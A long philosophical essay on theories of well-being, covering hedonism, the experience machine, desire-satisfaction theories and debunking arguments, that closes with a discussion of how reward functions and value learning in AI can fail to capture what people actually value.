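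But his experiment keeps the bias and makes it favour the machine, as Rowland notes. If status quo bias were the whole explanation, almost everyone should have stayed, but 13 of the 24 students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave. If the bias is equally strong in both directions, the proportion preferring reality without it should be about halfway between 84% and 54%, or 69%. We can't put much weight on this estimate, because the samples were small and the two stories differ in other ways, but it gives little support to the claim that reality doesn't matter to people.

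Another objection, from the philosopher Basil Smith, is that the students would have had to leave behind the people and places they knew, and wanting to keep these isn't necessarily a bias. If a woman refuses a better-paid job abroad because she is fond of her neighbours, it would be odd to call her merely irrational about change. But the students' neighbours would be simulations, so any student who stayed for their sake didn't think it was all-important for neighbours to be real.

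Weijers's story about Boris better separates a preference for reality from a preference for the familiar, because Boris is used to both reality and the machine. A slight majority (54.5%) thought the machine would be best for him, but Weijers made several changes to Nozick's story at once. In an earlier version of the experiment, about 48% of students who read about a stranger with an ordinary life chose the machine, compared with about 60% of those who read about a stranger already used to both. Familiarity therefore seems to account for around 12 percentage points, much less than the whole difference between the reactions to Boris and to Nozick's original.

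Rowland objects that Weijers made the machine far more enjoyable than reality. A student could think that reality is good for Boris in itself and still advise him to plug in, because the extra pleasure would benefit him more. One could add that 45% of the students thought the less enjoyable life would be best for Boris himself. Hedonists would be unlikely to say that unless they had misunderstood the story.

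Hindriks and Douven tested whether people object to the machine itself. Only 29% would use it, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences and 89% would take one that made them function better. So some of the reluctance is probably about being in a tank with electrodes attached. But people who take a pill can stay with their families and keep working, so they give up much less of reality than someone in a tank. The popularity of the functioning pill doesn't help us decide between the theories either. A hedonist would want it too, since people who function well usually enjoy themselves more.

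All these results concern the argument about plugging in, and only Rowland's comes close to testing whether P is better off than Q. Of the 81 people, 73 chose reality for Boris although it wouldn't make him happier. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most explained that reality matters in itself. Seven of the eight people who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant.

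This is good evidence that most people think reality counts for something, but it doesn't show how much. If two hotels cost the same and one has slightly nicer curtains, nearly everyone may choose that one, though hardly anyone would pay ten pounds extra for the curtains. Boris could choose reality without losing any enjoyment. To find out how much people think reality is worth to him, we would need to make it gradually less enjoyable and see when they changed their advice. The results from Weijers's students suggest that many would accept quite a large loss of enjoyment, though Weijers didn't vary the size of the loss.

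In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked people about a more extreme future, in which everyone is on a machine that provides pure pleasure without a simulated world. Only 5.3% thought it would be good. This is weak evidence about well-being, since a future can seem bad because it lacks art or knowledge, even if everyone in it is as well off as possible.

We can also test people's intuitions without any technology. Nozick points out that we wouldn't wish our children a very satisfying life based on deceptions they would never detect, with friends who secretly laughed at their work and a partner who was having affairs. Bramble replies that a family couldn't fake love for years without affecting the person's feelings. That may be true of most families, but as Berkovski says, life is short and some illusions last until death. A man whose wife begins an affair a month before he dies may never feel its effects.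 If we think that even this month went worse for him than he knew, our reason can't be a fear of machines.

### Where the wish for reality comes from

Even if nearly everyone agrees that P is better off than Q, a hedonist can offer a debunking argument, which tries to show that we should trust a belief less because of how we came to hold it. For example, a diner who thinks a restaurant is excellent because of a review should be less confident once she learns that the owner wrote it. She has lost her reason for her belief, although it may still be true.

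The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that our wish for contact with reality comes from pleasure. Real friends are more likely than false ones to help when we are ill, and people with true beliefs about ice are less likely to fall through it. If we learned to want real friends and true beliefs because they usually made us happier, it isn't surprising that we still want them when someone describes a machine in which they wouldn't make us happier.

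Silverstein also seems to think that people who refuse to plug in are still pursuing pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this assumes psychological hedonism, even though people who refuse the machine appear to be choosing less pleasure. It accepts the weaker claim that the thought of climbing into the tank may deter people, just as some people put off going to the dentist although they know they will suffer more later. But nobody has shown that this explains most refusals, and it can't explain why we think P is better off than Q, since neither of them has to climb into a tank.

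The more plausible part of Silverstein's argument is that we may now want contact with reality for its own sake, even though we first wanted it because of pleasure. Hedonists can compare this desire to that of Mill's miser, who came to love money in the same way. Few of us conclude that unspent money is good for him in itself, and perhaps we shouldn't conclude that contact with reality is good in itself for people who insist on it.

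However, the origin of a desire doesn't tell us whether its object is valuable. A man might take up the piano to impress a girl and end up loving music, and we don't think his love of music is a mistake. We think the miser is mistaken because, when we imagine his life with a larger bank balance and nothing else different, it doesn't seem any better for him. When we compare P and Q in the same way, most of us think that P's life is better.

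How we came to want reality can still affect how much evidence the desire gives us. If pleasure would have trained us to want reality whether or not it was good for us in itself, our wanting it is very little evidence that it is. This weakens the third step of the argument about plugging in, which treats the fact that so many people value reality as a sign that it is good for them. It may also weaken our confidence about P and Q, if the same training affects how we compare lives. But at most this leaves us not knowing whether P is better off, which doesn't support the claim that P is no better off.

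Crisp's debunking argument is about accomplishment. He suggests that in hunter-gatherer societies, people who achieved more probably got more food and esteem, and that children learn what to value from the attitudes of people around them. Understanding can be an accomplishment too, so this may also explain why we value understanding. He adds that achievements look less important from a wider perspective. Writing *War and Peace* isn't much compared with creating the universe, and if everyone were as clever as Einstein, we might not think so highly of doing physics as well as he did.

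These suggestions help to explain why we *admire* P. But admiration is partly comparative, whereas benefit needn't be. If every couple in the street turned out to have a happy marriage, a husband might stop feeling proud of his own, but he wouldn't benefit less from it. Esteem also seems a poor explanation of why it matters to us that our friends aren't pretending, because onlookers esteem a man with convincing false friends exactly as much as a man with real ones. An evolutionary explanation based on trust might do better, since people who couldn't recognise false friends would often have been harmed by them.

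Crisp also thinks that if everything we do is determined in advance, it isn't clear why Q should be any less autonomous than P. Even then, P's decision to leave her job is part of what causes her to leave it, whereas Q's apparent decision has no effect on what she experiences next, because the machine is replaying a recording.

### Whether the same reasoning discredits pleasure

Evolution presumably also explains why we like pleasure. Animals that enjoyed eating and hated being burned left more offspring, and they would have done so whether or not pleasure was good in any deeper sense. If an explanation like this discredits our belief that accomplishment is good for us, it seems to discredit the same belief about pleasure, which is the only thing hedonists think is good for us in itself.

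Crisp replies that the value of pleasure seems less contingent and less dependent on other people's opinions. Some cultures have cared little for individual accomplishment, but all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain. This difference counts against the suggestion that we value pleasure only because our parents did, but not against the evolutionary explanation, because we would expect a tendency that evolution gave to the whole species to appear in every culture.

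Katz's *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience* gives two better reasons for treating pleasure differently. One is that it is hard to see how we could be making the usual kind of mistake. Someone disgusted by a harmless food may project his disgust onto it and wrongly think that the food itself is bad. But a person in agony who thinks that her agony is bad isn't projecting the feeling onto anything else.

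Katz's other reason is that evolution sometimes makes us reliable. Our eyes evolved too, and that doesn't make us distrust them. He thinks pleasure and suffering plausibly reflect how our bodies are doing. Young mammals show their distress in ways their parents can understand, which helps them get food and warmth. So our awareness of these feelings, in ourselves and in others, may have evolved because it was accurate.

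This is an awkward argument for a hedonist to use. The pain of a burn is a fairly reliable sign of damaged skin, but hedonists think the damage is bad for us only because of the pain and other feelings it causes. If we trust pain because it indicates damage, we seem to have more reason to think the damage matters in itself. Katz does say that the feelings could also carry information about their own value, if they have any, and that a feeling and its value may not be separate things in nature. Both suggestions are possible, but a sceptic about value will want a reason to accept them. Katz thinks we can't decide whether debunking stops at pleasure until we understand much more about how thought, motivation and feeling work, including in the brain.

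His point about projection is stronger. We saw earlier that our direct awareness that pleasure is good can't show that nothing else is. Combined with a successful debunking argument, though, it might leave pleasure as the only thing whose goodness we still had evidence for. But debunking might also undermine claims the hedonist relies on. Crisp's claim that R's joyless life is worth nothing to her also rests on an intuition about a whole life, and natural selection may well have made us dread such a life for reasons unrelated to its value. If we can't trust our intuitions about P and Q, it isn't clear why we should trust our intuition about R.

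### Two men who feel equally well

We can compare healthy and unhealthy lives in the same way as P's and Q's. Berkovski describes Silvio, who develops cancer shortly before he dies in a car accident. The tumours cause no symptoms, he can do everything he could do before, and he never finds out about them. A second man's life is exactly like Silvio's except that he has no tumours. The second man is healthier but, as with the leaky heart valve, few people will think his life went any better for him.

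If health matters to us only when it affects how we feel, hedonists can argue that perhaps every other good works the same way. Berkovski points out that the argument against hedonism from deception has the same form. In both arguments, we compare two lives that feel alike and ask whether one is better. The answer seems to be no for health but yes for friendship or achievement. So Silvio's case doesn't support the general claim that only experience matters, and Q's case doesn't show that health matters in itself.

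To separate health from the rest of what Q lacks, we can imagine three women who have the experience of running four mornings a week for thirty years. Anna really runs. Beth lies in a tank, and her muscles waste away. Carla lies in a tank too, but the machine exercises her muscles electrically, so her heart and lungs are as good as Anna's. If reality matters, Anna is better off than Beth. But Carla doesn't seem any better off than Beth, although she is much fitter. Beth and Carla both lack the running itself and the company of anyone they seemed to run with.

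We would probably all choose to be Carla rather than Beth, and to have a body without Silvio's tumours. But we could have the better body without giving anything up, as Boris could have reality, and we may be unable to help thinking that it might come in useful. If Silvio had to give up a week's holiday to be rid of tumours that would never affect him, it is hard to believe that the exchange would be good for him.

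A defender of health could try a debunking argument of her own. Most of us learned to care about health when illness hurt or kept us in bed, so we may overlook any value health has when nothing hurts. This argument is no worse than the hedonist's argument about reality, and it has the same limits. It gives us a reason to be less sure that Silvio's tumours did him no harm, but no reason to think they harmed him.

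Silvio's case would be different if he had taken pride in his health. Suppose he had told his friends every week how glad he was to have nothing wrong with him. We might then feel a little sorry for him, as we do for the man whose friends are only pretending. But we would feel sorry because he was wrong about something he cared about. We might not feel sorry at all for a man who had the same tumours but never thought about his health.

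## What indirect valuation does to desire-satisfaction theories

A desire-satisfaction theorist can easily explain why we feel sorrier for Silvio if he cared about his health. If he wanted a body free of disease for its own sake, the tumours frustrated that desire, although he never found out. If he wanted to be healthy only in order to feel well, they frustrated no desire that counts on most versions of the theory, because he felt well until he died. So for these theorists, whether health is good for a person in itself depends on whether she values it indirectly.

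### The collapse argument

Suppose a woman values everything indirectly except her own experiences. If only final desires count, we can argue like this:

1. A person benefits only from getting what she wants for its own sake.
2. The only things this woman wants for their own sakes are experiences of her own.
3. So this woman benefits only from experiences of her own.

The argument is valid, and most desire theorists already accept its first premise. They hoped to look beyond how people feel, but their theory implies that only experiences benefit her.

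The second premise is very unlikely to be true of everyone, and it needs the words "of her own". A student who takes electric shocks in Elaine's place may want an end to Elaine's pain for its own sake. On the simplest desire theory, the end of her pain is then good for the student, although the student never felt that pain.

We can also apply the argument to one good at a time, which is more realistic. A man may want friendship and knowledge for their own sakes, but want health only because illness is unpleasant and gets in his way. On the desire theory, friendship and knowledge are then good for him in themselves and health isn't. Health and exercise are the goods most likely to be excluded in this way, since most of us seem to care little about a leaky heart valve that its owner never notices.

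None of this refutes the desire theory. Its defenders wanted it to fit each person, and since the woman in the argument cares only about experiences, the theory implies that everything good for her lies inside her own head. Van Weelden points out that, on the view that the good thing is whatever the person wants, everything good for someone could in principle lie outside his head.

The argument does make the theory somewhat less appealing, however. People who prefer it to hedonism often have in mind someone like Parfit's exile. If the second premise were true of her, she would want only to believe that her children were thriving and to enjoy believing it, so a forged letter would satisfy her desire as well as their actually thriving would. Someone who prefers the desire theory because people care about more than their feelings therefore cannot consistently hold that feelings are all people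 ultimately care about.

Even a complete collapse wouldn't take us all the way to hedonism. It would give us a theory on which the good things in a person's life are the experiences she *wants*, and people may not want experiences in proportion to how pleasant they are. Suppose a woman can spend the evening in a hot bath or listening to a requiem that will make her cry. The bath would be pleasant to degree 8, but she wants it only with a strength of 3. The requiem would be pleasant to degree 2, and she wants it with a strength of 7. The hedonist will recommend the bath and the desire theorist the requiem. Parfit has a real example. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. (He may have wanted to get his thoughts *right*, in which case he wanted more than an experience.)

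If someone did want each experience exactly as much as it was pleasant, the two theories would imply that she was equally well off, but for different reasons. Pallies thinks this difference matters, though some philosophers might not, and asks us to imagine a hedonist who says that pleasure is the only good but that its value depends on how much knowledge, achievement and friendship the person has. This hedonist might always agree with list theorists about how well someone's life was going. They would still think he was wrong, because they think friendship is good for us and he thinks it only affects the value of our pleasures.

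The two theories agree about the woman only while her desires stay the same. If she came to want fitness for its own sake, it would become good for her in itself according to the desire theory, but not according to hedonism.

### Fitness without the feeling, and the feeling without fitness

We can compare the theories using two possible outcomes of a year of running. In the first, the runner's heart becomes healthier, but she never feels any different, nobody tells her, and she can do exactly what she could before. In the second, she feels wonderfully healthy but is no healthier than when she started. The table shows whether each outcome gives her anything good for her in itself under each theory.

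| Theory | Healthier, but never feels it | Feels healthier, but isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | Yes, the pleasant feeling |
| List theory that includes health and pleasure | Yes, her health | Yes, the pleasant feeling |
| Hybrid theory on which health benefits her only if she enjoys it | No | No, unless the theory also counts pleasure by itself |
| Desire theory, if she wants health only as a means to feeling well | No | Yes, the feeling |
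| Desire theory, if she wants health for its own sake and doesn't care how she feels | Yes, her health | No |
| Desire theory, if she wants health both for its own sake and as a means to feeling well | Yes, her health | Yes, the feeling |

A hybrid theorist who requires only that she *want* her health, not that she enjoy it, will say the first outcome benefits her if she wants it.

If she wants both things, the desire theorist also has to consider what she fails to get. Suppose she wants to be healthier with a strength of 4 and to feel better with a strength of 6. On the simple theory that subtracts frustrated desires from satisfied ones, getting only the health gives her a score of 4 − 6 = −2, and getting only the feeling gives her 6 − 4 = 2. So the theory can treat health as good for her in itself and still imply that she is better off with the feeling than with the health. If the strengths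 were swapped, it would imply that she is better off with the health.

The fifth row seems to be a problem for the desire theory, which implies that a woman who doesn't care how she feels gains nothing from feeling wonderful. A hedonist or a list theorist will say that she obviously does. But such a woman may not exist. Mariqueo-Russell thinks it is a feature of human psychology that we have standing desires for good feelings, which we keep even when we aren't thinking about them. If so, almost everyone belongs in one of the other two rows, and the practical question is how much they want health *besides* the feeling.

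### Pleasure as a satisfied desire

We can also bring the two theories together by starting from hedonism. Preference hedonists think that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it for how it feels. Heathwood's *Hedonism* describes C. D. Broad's reading of Sidgwick, on which calling an experience pleasant means saying that one likes it for qualities other than its pleasantness, such as warmth or fizz. The account would be circular if one had to like the experience for its pleasantness.

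Heathwood supports this kind of account with an imaginary creature that is neither attracted to the supposed feeling of pleasure nor bothered by the supposed feeling of pain. It seems wrong to say that this creature is in pain when nothing bothers it. For preference hedonists, how much someone wants an experience also determines how pleasant it is. Similarly, Parfit says that a pain is worse the more unwanted it is.

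This removes the disagreement about the bath and the requiem. If the woman wants the requiem more, for how it feels while she is listening, then it is more pleasant than the bath. A preference hedonist and a desire theorist who counts only wanted experiences therefore always agree, as long as both measure her desire at the time of the experience.

Bramble objected that we want a headache to stop because it hurts, not the other way round. A preference hedonist can reply that we object to the throbbing. "Because it hurts" may just mean that we dislike the throbbing for how it feels, rather than because it is a sign of illness or stops us from working. This seems a fair reading of what people say, though it won't satisfy anyone who thinks we can feel the hurting in addition to the throbbing.

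In his 2005 dissertation, Heathwood goes further and argues that the best form of the desire theory and the best form of hedonism are the same theory. If a bather wants to be having a certain sensation and is having it, she has a satisfied desire, and he thinks that is what a sensory pleasure is. But people are also pleased *about* things, such as their team's victory, and a supporter may be pleased about a victory without any particular sensation. The argument for identifying the two theories concerns this second kind of pleasure:

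1. According to the best desire theory, a person benefits when she wants something to be so and takes it to be so.
2. According to the best hedonism, a person benefits when she is pleased that something is so.
3. To be pleased that something is so is to want it to be so and take it to be so.
4. So the two theories describe the same benefit.

If this is right, the table changes. On Heathwood's version of the desire theory, the runner's well-being depends on whether she thinks she is healthy, not on whether she is. So even if she wants health for its own sake, the second outcome benefits her and the first doesn't. The theories then agree about her whether or not she values health indirectly.

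The desire theorist has to give up a lot to reach this agreement. She can no longer say that the exile is better off if her children thrive. She also can't say that Q misses anything on the experience machine, because Q believes she has written a novel. Mariqueo-Russell says that Heathwood's theory is better understood as a mental state theory than as a desire theory.

Hedonists have to give something up too. The hedonism in the second step is about an attitude, and a person may have the attitude while feeling nothing. Pallies notes that Fred Feldman, who defends a hedonism of this kind, accepts that one can take pleasure in something without feeling any pleasure. A severely depressed man might want his team to win, see that they have won, and feel completely flat. According to the third step, he is pleased. Many hedonists will say that he isn't, or that if he is, being pleased in this way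 does him no good. Someone who became a hedonist because pleasure feels good shouldn't accept the second step without an argument that the attitude matters when the feeling is missing.

### If wanting an experience makes it good

Preference hedonism has its own problem, which we can call the extension problem. A preference hedonist thinks the warmth of a bath is good for the bather when she wants it for how it feels, but not when she doesn't want it. So her wanting the warmth seems to be what makes it good for her. But she also wants friendship for its own sake, and it is hard to see why wanting friendship doesn't make it good for her too.

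The preference hedonist can reply that a person's desires only settle which of her experiences are pleasant, and that pleasantness makes those experiences good. But on this account, for an experience to be pleasant is just for it to be wanted for how it feels. The preference hedonist must therefore explain why being wanted matters when the thing wanted is a feeling but not when it is a friend. He can't easily appeal to the principle that a benefit has to be felt, because that principle fits badly with an attitude account of pleasure.

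Crisp's later view, that enjoyable experiences share a special feeling tone, would avoid this problem. The bath is then good for the bather because of how it feels, whether or not she wants it, so there is nothing to extend to friendship. But on this view she might be as indifferent to the feeling tone as R is to her novel, and R's case would then be a much weaker argument for hedonism.

Crisp could try to show that it is impossible to be indifferent to the special feeling. But if it is impossible because the feeling includes being attracted to something, his view faces the extension problem again.

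The alternative is to accept the extension. The ordinary desire theory does this by counting everything we want for its own sake. Pallies does it by counting everything we are disposed to take pleasure in, where taking pleasure in something means having a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares happened to cause me pleasant feelings that didn't represent them, I wouldn't be taking pleasure in solar flares. The runner who feels good after a run may likewise be taking pleasure in the warmth of her legs and not in her fitness. If so, her attitudes don't make her fitness good for her in itself.

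Pallies doesn't need to decide which desires are final. Suppose someone gets a ticket to a carnival and is then prevented from going. Most desire theorists say that the ticket did him no good because he wanted it only as a means. Pallies says that he benefited if he took pleasure in having the ticket, apart from the thought of going. This is plausible about a child who keeps the ticket under his pillow. But it may bring back some of the double counting that the restriction to final desires was meant to prevent. If Ana delights in her gym membership, her bus pass and her health, then on this view each of them is good for her in itself, and she does better than Ben, who enjoys his exercise just as much but has no membership or bus pass. Pallies can reply that Ana has more things in her life that delight her, so perhaps she is better off.

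Pallies also argues that thinking something is good isn't enough to make it good for you. In his example, Eva's parents taught her that walking to work through the park is better than walking through the city. As an adult, she still values these walks and thinks they are good for her, but she takes no pleasure in them or in the thought of them. If she gradually stopped valuing them, she wouldn't seem to lose anything. Pallies chose a walk through the park because few people would put it on a list of objective goods. If we replaced it with health or knowledge, our reaction might depend on whether we thought these were good for Eva anyway.

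### Getting what one wanted and being disappointed

Some people get what they want and then wish they hadn't pursued it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick says that what we desire may turn out to be a "Dead Sea apple", a fruit that looks delicious but tastes foul. If well-being is getting what we want, these people should have benefited.

Often people wanted the disappointing thing only as a means. A man trains for a year because he thinks fit people have more energy. He gets fit and is as tired as ever. This case is no problem for the desire theorist, because energy was the only thing the man wanted for its own sake, and he didn't get it.

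The harder case is someone who wanted the thing itself. Suppose a woman has wanted a doctorate for twenty years, but not for the salary or the pleasure of the ceremony. When she gets it, she feels only disappointment and concludes that it has done her no good. Mariqueo-Russell limits the problem to cases like hers, in which a person is disappointed and gets no good feeling at all. This excludes someone who hoped for a large piece of cake and got a small one, because they are disappointed but still get some pleasure from eating it.

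She may have been wrong about what having a doctorate would be like, or about how much it would matter to her, so it doesn't follow that she wanted the feeling all along. If we had offered her the feeling without the doctorate when she was thirty, she might have refused.

Heathwood replies that the woman no longer wants the doctorate once she has it, and that a desire counts as satisfied only if it lasts until its object arrives. This fits people who stop wanting something just before they get it. But the philosopher William Lauinger objects that some people go on wanting something even while it disappoints them. The woman may be disappointed with her doctorate and still be horrified if the university proposed to take it back.

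Heathwood's requirement also creates problems in other cases. Mariqueo-Russell imagines someone who has long wanted to climb Mount Ijen but loses the desire moments before reaching the top. It is at least somewhat plausible that finishing the climb still makes this person's life go better. If so, the desire theorist needs to say *when* the benefit arrives. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, points out that the desire theory doesn't make this clear, whereas list theorists can say that people benefit while they have the goods on the list.

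The woman might not have wanted the doctorate if she had been better informed. But Mariqueo-Russell doubts that information always prevents disappointment, since even a perfectly rational, well-informed person could be disappointed.

His own solution is that she didn't get what she wanted. Many desires are conjunctive, meaning that they are for several things together and are satisfied only if we get all of them. She may have wanted to have a doctorate *and* to belong among scholars, and then found herself as much an outsider as before. She thinks her desire has been satisfied because she has the certificate, but she got only one of the two things she wanted.

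This describes many disappointments well, but it is suspiciously easy to give such a description, because whenever someone is disappointed, we can add another condition to what she wanted and say that it wasn't met. We need evidence of the extra condition besides the disappointment, for example that she used to talk about the conversations she would have with colleagues. The theory also seems too harsh if a desire for two things gives her nothing when she gets only one, since the certificate might still be worth something to her.

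The content of the missing condition also matters. If she wanted to belong among scholars, the desire theorist can explain her disappointment without saying that she cared about her feelings. But if the missing condition is always that the thing should feel good when we get it, every final desire is partly a desire for an experience. The desire theory wouldn't collapse completely, because she would still need the doctorate as well as the feeling, but it would be close to a hybrid theory on which nothing benefits us unless we enjoy it. The exile would then get nothing from her children's good lives unless she heard about them.

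A desire theorist could instead accept that the doctorate was good for her and that she is wrong to think otherwise. People who believe that an undiscovered success can benefit someone already accept benefits that nobody feels. But the theorist would be overruling the woman's judgment about her own life, and many people adopt the desire theory because they don't want to do that.

### Whether desires matter because of the feelings they produce

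In *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, Fanciullo argues that getting what we want affects our well-being through feelings, and that most desire theories can't explain why those feelings matter. He distinguishes two kinds of desire. A positive desire, such as a desire for pizza, tends to produce joy when we think we are getting the thing and disappointment when we think we aren't. An aversion, such as an aversion to missing a flight, tends to produce dread when we think it is going to happen and relief when we think it isn't. Because these feelings depend on what we believe, a traveller who thinks he has reached the airport in time will be relieved even if his plane has already left.

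Fanciullo then imagines a day on which a person stares at a wall and feels nothing. He thinks a day of only joy or only relief would be better for her, and a day of only dread or only disappointment would be worse. He says he can only report his own intuitions, but most people will probably share them.

His target is the theory that the only thing good for us is getting what we positively desire, and the only thing bad for us is getting what we are averse to. Suppose your pizza never arrives and you are disappointed. The argument is roughly this:

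1. Your disappointment is bad for you.
2. On this theory, it can be bad for you only if you are averse to it.
3. You know that you are disappointed, so you know that you are getting something you are averse to.
4. Knowing this makes you feel anxiety or dread.
5. So whenever disappointment is bad for you, you also feel anxiety or dread.

But people are often disappointed about a pizza without feeling any anxiety. If they did feel it, the anxiety would also be bad for them, and the theorist would need a second aversion to explain why. That aversion would produce more anxiety, and so on without end. Fanciullo thinks relief raises the same problem in reverse, since wanting to feel relieved and knowing that we do should also give us joy.

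The fourth step seems the weakest. Someone can know he has a headache and be averse to it without also feeling dread. Dread seems to accompany aversions to things that threaten us, but not every aversion to a feeling we already have. If disappointment is like a headache in this way, the desire theorist can say that it is bad for us because we don't want to feel it, and there is no second feeling to explain. Fanciullo says that the link between aversion and anxiety seems hard to deny, which is true in the case of missed flights.

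He suggests another reply himself in a footnote. Perhaps feeling joy just *is* seeing a desire as satisfied, and feeling disappointment just is seeing it as frustrated. Then the theorist doesn't need a further desire to explain why these feelings matter. This is similar to Heathwood's view that being pleased is wanting something and taking it to be so, and it has the same problem, since well-being no longer depends on the facts about the world.

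Pallies denies that disappointment comes from a positive attitude. Romeo longs for Juliet and would be miserable to learn that they will never be together. Pallies says Romeo has two attitudes, a pleasant one towards being with her and an unpleasant one towards being without her, and that his misery comes from the second.

If Fanciullo's argument succeeds, it shows that some feelings are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. He says this gives hedonism a limited advantage but falls far short of showing that *only* feelings matter. A desire theorist could accept his conclusion by counting pleasant feelings as good for us alongside satisfied desires. She would lose the simplicity of explaining all well-being by what people want. But she could then agree with most of us that a woman who gets good news about her heart benefits from the relief, and perhaps also from having a healthy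 heart.

### Changing what one values

If what is good for us depends on what we value, we may be able to improve our lives by changing our values. Shogenji (2025) develops this idea into a theory in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*. He holds that a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of then match the conditions she values then. He uses "valuing" something to mean wanting it, enjoying it or believing it to be good.

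On this theory, the runner doesn't benefit from a healthier heart that she knows nothing about. She also doesn't benefit from wrongly thinking that she is healthier, because people can only be aware of what is true. But Shogenji says he would be happy to replace awareness with belief, provided we warn people against deceiving themselves for short-term gains. With that change, he would agree with Heathwood that merely thinking she was healthier would benefit her.

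Shogenji wants to explain how values can be defective without saying that some things are good for everyone. In his example, a person is choosing between becoming a musician and living in idle indulgence, and she now values both equally. If she becomes a musician, she will come to value that life more. If she chooses idleness, she will eventually get bored. But she may still prefer her idle life to a musician's, because she has come to hate discipline.

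Suppose a musician values the musical life at 8 and the idle life at 2, while an idler values the musical life at 3 and the idle life at 5. Each prefers her own life. Shogenji thinks we should judge each life by the values the person would have while living it, so we compare 8 with 5, and the musical life is better. A person's values are defective if she will regret getting what she values, in the sense that another life open to her would have scored higher by the values she would have had while living it.

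The 8 and the 5 may not be comparable, since they come from different sets of values. Shogenji accepts that such comparisons sometimes have no answer, as when someone could have become either a happy musician or a happy philosopher. He thinks the idler is different because idleness leads to dissatisfaction. But the idler might be somewhat bored and still rate her life highly by her own standards. The obvious way to compare the two women would be to ask how satisfied each *feels*, but then the theory would depend a good deal on hedonism.

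Almost any life is hard to keep up without health, whatever the person values. Shogenji therefore recommends that people who value health only as a means come to like looking after it, and not just put up with it for the sake of other things. They can do this by spending time with people who enjoy exercise, for example, or by starting with something they are likely to succeed at. A man who gets up at six to swim because his doctor told him to will match his values better if he learns to love swimming.

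A desire theorist can give this advice without admitting that health is on an objective list. Health would be good for the swimmer because he valued it, and he would have a reason to value it because he had to look after it anyway. A hedonist would give him similar advice, because he would enjoy his mornings more. The list theorist will say that if health is good for him in itself, both have left out the main reason to love it.

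The same reasoning supports less attractive advice. Shogenji recommends keeping our values malleable so that we can adapt when something becomes unattainable, and he connects this with Buddhist ideas about non-attachment. Suppose a woman with heart failure used to love walking in the hills and will never do it again. She can't repair her heart, but she may be able to stop caring about hill walking. This may well be wise. But if she stops caring completely, and everything else in her life suits her just as well, his theory implies that she is no worse off than when she could walk in the hills.

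Mariqueo-Russell thinks we have no reason of self-interest to acquire new desires just to satisfy them, even if doing so would raise our well-being. A desire theorist could then reject a pill that made us want whatever we already had. This helps less with the woman with heart failure, because giving up a hopeless desire is different from acquiring one that is easy to satisfy, and Mariqueo-Russell himself thinks it prudent to lose desires we can't satisfy.

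Many people will still think that she has lost something. Shogenji wouldn't accept this as an objection, because he gives intuitions about such cases no role in choosing between theories. He judges a theory by whether it gives each person good reasons to pursue her well-being and indicates how she can achieve it. But a list theorist could deny that a good reason has to appeal to the woman's present values. And if she sometimes thinks that it was better when she could walk, she may be making a judgment about her life that she can't express within Shogenji's theory, since by her present values nothing is missing.

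## What this means for telling machines what people value

A friend who wants to help the woman with heart failure can ask her whether she misses the hills, and why. A machine usually has less to go on. Its engineers may have it infer what she values from what she does, or they may give it a rule for scoring outcomes and let it find ways to score highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes AI alignment as the project of ensuring that AI reliably acts in accordance with people's values. It matters to this project whether someone wants fitness for its own sake or only for the feeling it brings, because a capable machine may find a way to provide either without the other.

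Engineers call the scoring rule a reward function. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the machine takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. The reward function gives this step a number, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and the machine tries to maximise the total over time:

total = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Later rewards count for less if the number γ is below 1, and count in full if it is exactly 1. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and the best policy has the highest total reward on average. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes a textbook that compares these rewards to pleasure and pain. The comparison can mislead because the reward is only a number, and engineers can reward a machine for someone's fitness as easily as for her enjoyment.

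### Two rewards that fit the same mornings

Suppose a machine watches the runner choose each morning between a run and the sofa. A run gives her 1 unit of fitness and 1 unit of enjoyment, and the sofa gives her neither. She will run whether she is maximising fitness or enjoyment, so the machine could not tell which from her choices, even after forty years.

The mornings she stays on the sofa don't help a machine tell whether she values fitness or enjoyment. Many systems that learn from people assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. In the most common model, the chance that someone chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × value), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. If β is 2, the model predicts that she will run on e²/(e² + 1) of mornings, or about 88%. The prediction is the same whether she values fitness or enjoyment, since both are 1 for the run and 0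 for the sofa.

Now suppose she could also take a pill that gives her 2 units of enjoyment and no fitness, or do a drill that gives her 2 units of fitness and no enjoyment. A reward function might also count both goods, by adding or multiplying them.

| Option | Fitness | Enjoyment | Fitness + enjoyment | Fitness × enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
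| Pill | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Drill | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

All four ways of scoring rank the run above the sofa, so they all fit the machine's data so far. But a machine that maximises fitness will now choose the drill for her, and one that maximises enjoyment will choose the pill. A machine that adds the two, as a simple list theory would, scores the run no higher than either. Only multiplying ranks the run first, roughly as we would expect from a hybrid theory on which fitness and enjoyment benefit her in combination. Yudkowsky's refusal of the pills that simulate the joy of discovery is the kind of evidence this machine lacks.

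Gabriel notes that computer scientists call this problem "degeneracy". For any behaviour we observe, many reward functions would make it the best thing to do. He adds that it may be impossible to choose between them without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. A machine that treats his choices as roughly rational may infer that he truly prefers to smoke.

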